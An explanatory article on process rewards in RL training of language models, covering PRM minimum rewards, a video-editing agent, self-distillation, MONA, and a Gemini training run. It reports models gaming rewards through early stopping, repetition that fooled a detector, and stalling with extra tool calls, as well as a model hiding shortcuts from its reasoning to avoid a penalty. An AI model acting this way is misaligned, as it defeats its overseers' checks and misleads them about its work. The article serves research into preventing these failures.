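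This is a different objective rather than a form of shaping. It fails the constant-sum condition because the lowest step score varies, even among correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus its lowest step score. An answer whose lowest score is 0.9 earns 1.9, and one whose lowest score is 0.4 earns 1.4. With β = 0.5, this difference in reward multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.7. The experiments used β = 0.001, so at the KL-regularised optimum the second answer would almost never appear.

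An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. This removes the incentive to pile up good steps but creates one to stop early. In the example, stopping after step 4 would raise the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. Cheng and colleagues attribute the "Thank you" responses to the PRM's design, but the minimum rewards the policy for exploiting that design.

The method's credit assignment can also favour the worse of two steps. Suppose the first step scores 0.2 and the policy can follow it with a step that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.1. The 0.9 step gets zero credit because the first step is still the lowest, while the 0.1 step becomes the lowest and gets 0.1. Training then favours the 0.1 step, although it lowers the minimum from 0.2 to 0.1. If the poorer step scores below zero, its credit is negative and training favours the better step. The paper's PRM tends to give wrong steps negative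 scores, so the problem is probably limited to responses whose steps all score above zero.

In the experiments, the minimum worked far better than the sum. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The last column shows results from combining step scores on every problem with a reward for right answers on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Right answers only | Combined |
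|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed by runs rewarded only for right answers. But every run that relied only on the process reward model (PRM) eventually ended in reward hacking, in one example at training step 270. The table doesn't show this because it reports the best checkpoint from each run.

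The second model's 53.3 average also depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the model's three trained versions average 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0. For the other two models, the combined reward still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23, so the case for combining the rewards doesn't depend on that one result.

Checks of the final answer can also fail. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the automatic check began accepting long, repetitive responses as correct at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried counting responses flagged by a repetition detector as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

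### Step rewards for a video editor

The experiments so far used mathematics, where a solution takes a few dozen steps at most. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested step rewards on a longer task, editing film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, then tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The model had at most 100 turns to deliver a result, and in each turn it could call tools to look at frames, analyse sound or edit files.

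The tasks were of four types: choosing shots for a stretch of trailer, putting shots in order, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. For choosing and ordering, the outcome score, from 0 to 1, measured agreement with the released trailer. For trimming, it combined a similar measure with a rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For sound and transitions, it was Gemini's rating alone.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times, scoring it 1, 0 or −1 each time, and the average was the process reward. Training compared this average with those of other attempts at the same turn, multiplied the result by λ, and added it to GRPO's credit for the outcome. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell to zero by update 30.

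| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering | Trimming | Sound and transitions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome and fixed process reward | 0.482 | ≈0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome and decaying process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
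| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

When process rewards were added at a fixed weight, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone on three of the four types of task. On choosing shots, it did worse than the untrained model. After update 30, its process scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. In tests, it made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. It also reached the limit on turns or text before finishing in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training.

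The rules for scoring turns may explain this. A turn earned 1 for finding new, relevant information and 0 for routine file operations, and a valid output file earned nothing by itself, so a turn that gathered more evidence could score higher than one that delivered the result. Running out of turns hurt the outcome but didn't lower any turn's credit, because training credited each turn only with its own process score. Crediting steps separately avoids the problem with sums, but it didn't stop the model from delaying the end of the task.

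The decaying weight largely solved this problem. Only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget, and the overall score was the highest of all. Sound and transitions accounted for 0.030 of the 0.034 gain over outcome-only training. This task was the longest, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that outcome rewards were less effective on it because attempts mixed good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on this task as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43–55% good and 9–12% bad on the other tasks.

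From update 30 onward, the objective was the same as in outcome-only training, as it is after a developer phases out a milestone bonus. But a single run can't show that the early process rewards caused the whole improvement.

Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. They repeated every test four times, but that measures variation between one trained model's attempts, not between training runs. The decaying run continued the fixed run from update 20, and the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed run's results, so a fresh run with the same schedule would be a better test. The task with the largest gain had only 26 test problems. Its outcome score came from a Gemini model, as did the process reward, so both might favor outputs that human editors wouldn't.

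### Dense feedback without a reward

The last two rows of the table show what happened when every token received feedback but no reward. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the original model receives extra information and acts as a teacher. The trained model learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in its own attempts. One teacher received reference answers, and the other a suggestion from Gemini for each turn.

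The first version hardly changed the model, and the second nearly destroyed its ability to do the tasks. After training with suggestions, attempts shrank from 42 turns to 12, and reasoning per turn fell from 644 characters to 59. In 35% of attempts, the model never looked at a single image. A teacher that has a suggested action has less need to reason. Imitating it may have taught the model to skip reasoning even though the model had no suggestions to use instead.

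Zhao and colleagues do not establish a cause. They found that the second teacher disagreed with the model about 15 times as much as the first and produced much larger gradients. With reference answers, nearly half the disagreement fell in 5% of the turns, so averaging over every token may have diluted that signal. Self-distillation also used one attempt per task in each update, while the reward-based methods used eight, so the same number of updates did not mean the same amount of data.

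### Changing the optimum on purpose

Developers sometimes want step feedback to change which policy is best, because the policy that earns the highest outcome reward does so by cheating. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which could gain by influencing users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action instead earns only the rating users give that action, the assistant gains nothing from changing what users will want later.

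Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, rather than with its reward-to-go. The overseer considers whether the action looks useful for the future, but training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

One MONA experiment used test-driven development, in which a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose the reward is whether the program passes the model's own tests. If thorough tests lead to a pass 60% of the time and trivial tests always do, ordinary training credits them with 0.6 and 1.0, so it favours trivial tests. If an overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3, MONA favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to see that trivial tests look worse,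 without knowing that they would earn more reward later.

Adding the approval to the ordinary rewards would be less reliable. The totals would be 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.3 for trivial ones, and the order would reverse if the overseer preferred thorough tests slightly less. Most of MONA's protection comes from not crediting actions with later rewards.

Ignoring later rewards also broke the guarantee for valid potentials in the earlier example with A, B and C. That was an error because the developer wanted the original optimum, whereas a developer using MONA expects the original optimum to be a cheat. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced in three settings: test-driven development, reviews of loan applications, and a grid world in which an agent could interfere with the camera that monitored it.

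A drawback of MONA is that the policy can learn only those long-term plans whose steps the overseer recognises as good. If a set of tests would catch more bugs but looks odd to the overseer, MONA discourages the policy from writing them, while ordinary training with a reliable outcome reward could reinforce them. The incentive to cheat also comes back if the overseer waits to see how an action turned out before approving it, and Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates individual steps may really be judging their results.

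### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally changed a model's objective. A penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts, such as passing a task's checks without doing the task properly, also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut.

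*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features suggesting shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

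If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The terms used to describe shortcuts fell by far more, so anyone who tracked only those terms would have concluded that the training was working.

The odds that a shortcut was silent rather than open rose by a factor of 4.5. At the KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.1, a penalty of only 0.15 on responses that mention a shortcut would produce that shift. But the penalty would also make shortcuts less common overall at that optimum, so it can't by itself explain why they increased. The reward for completing tasks may have favoured shortcuts throughout the run.

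Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
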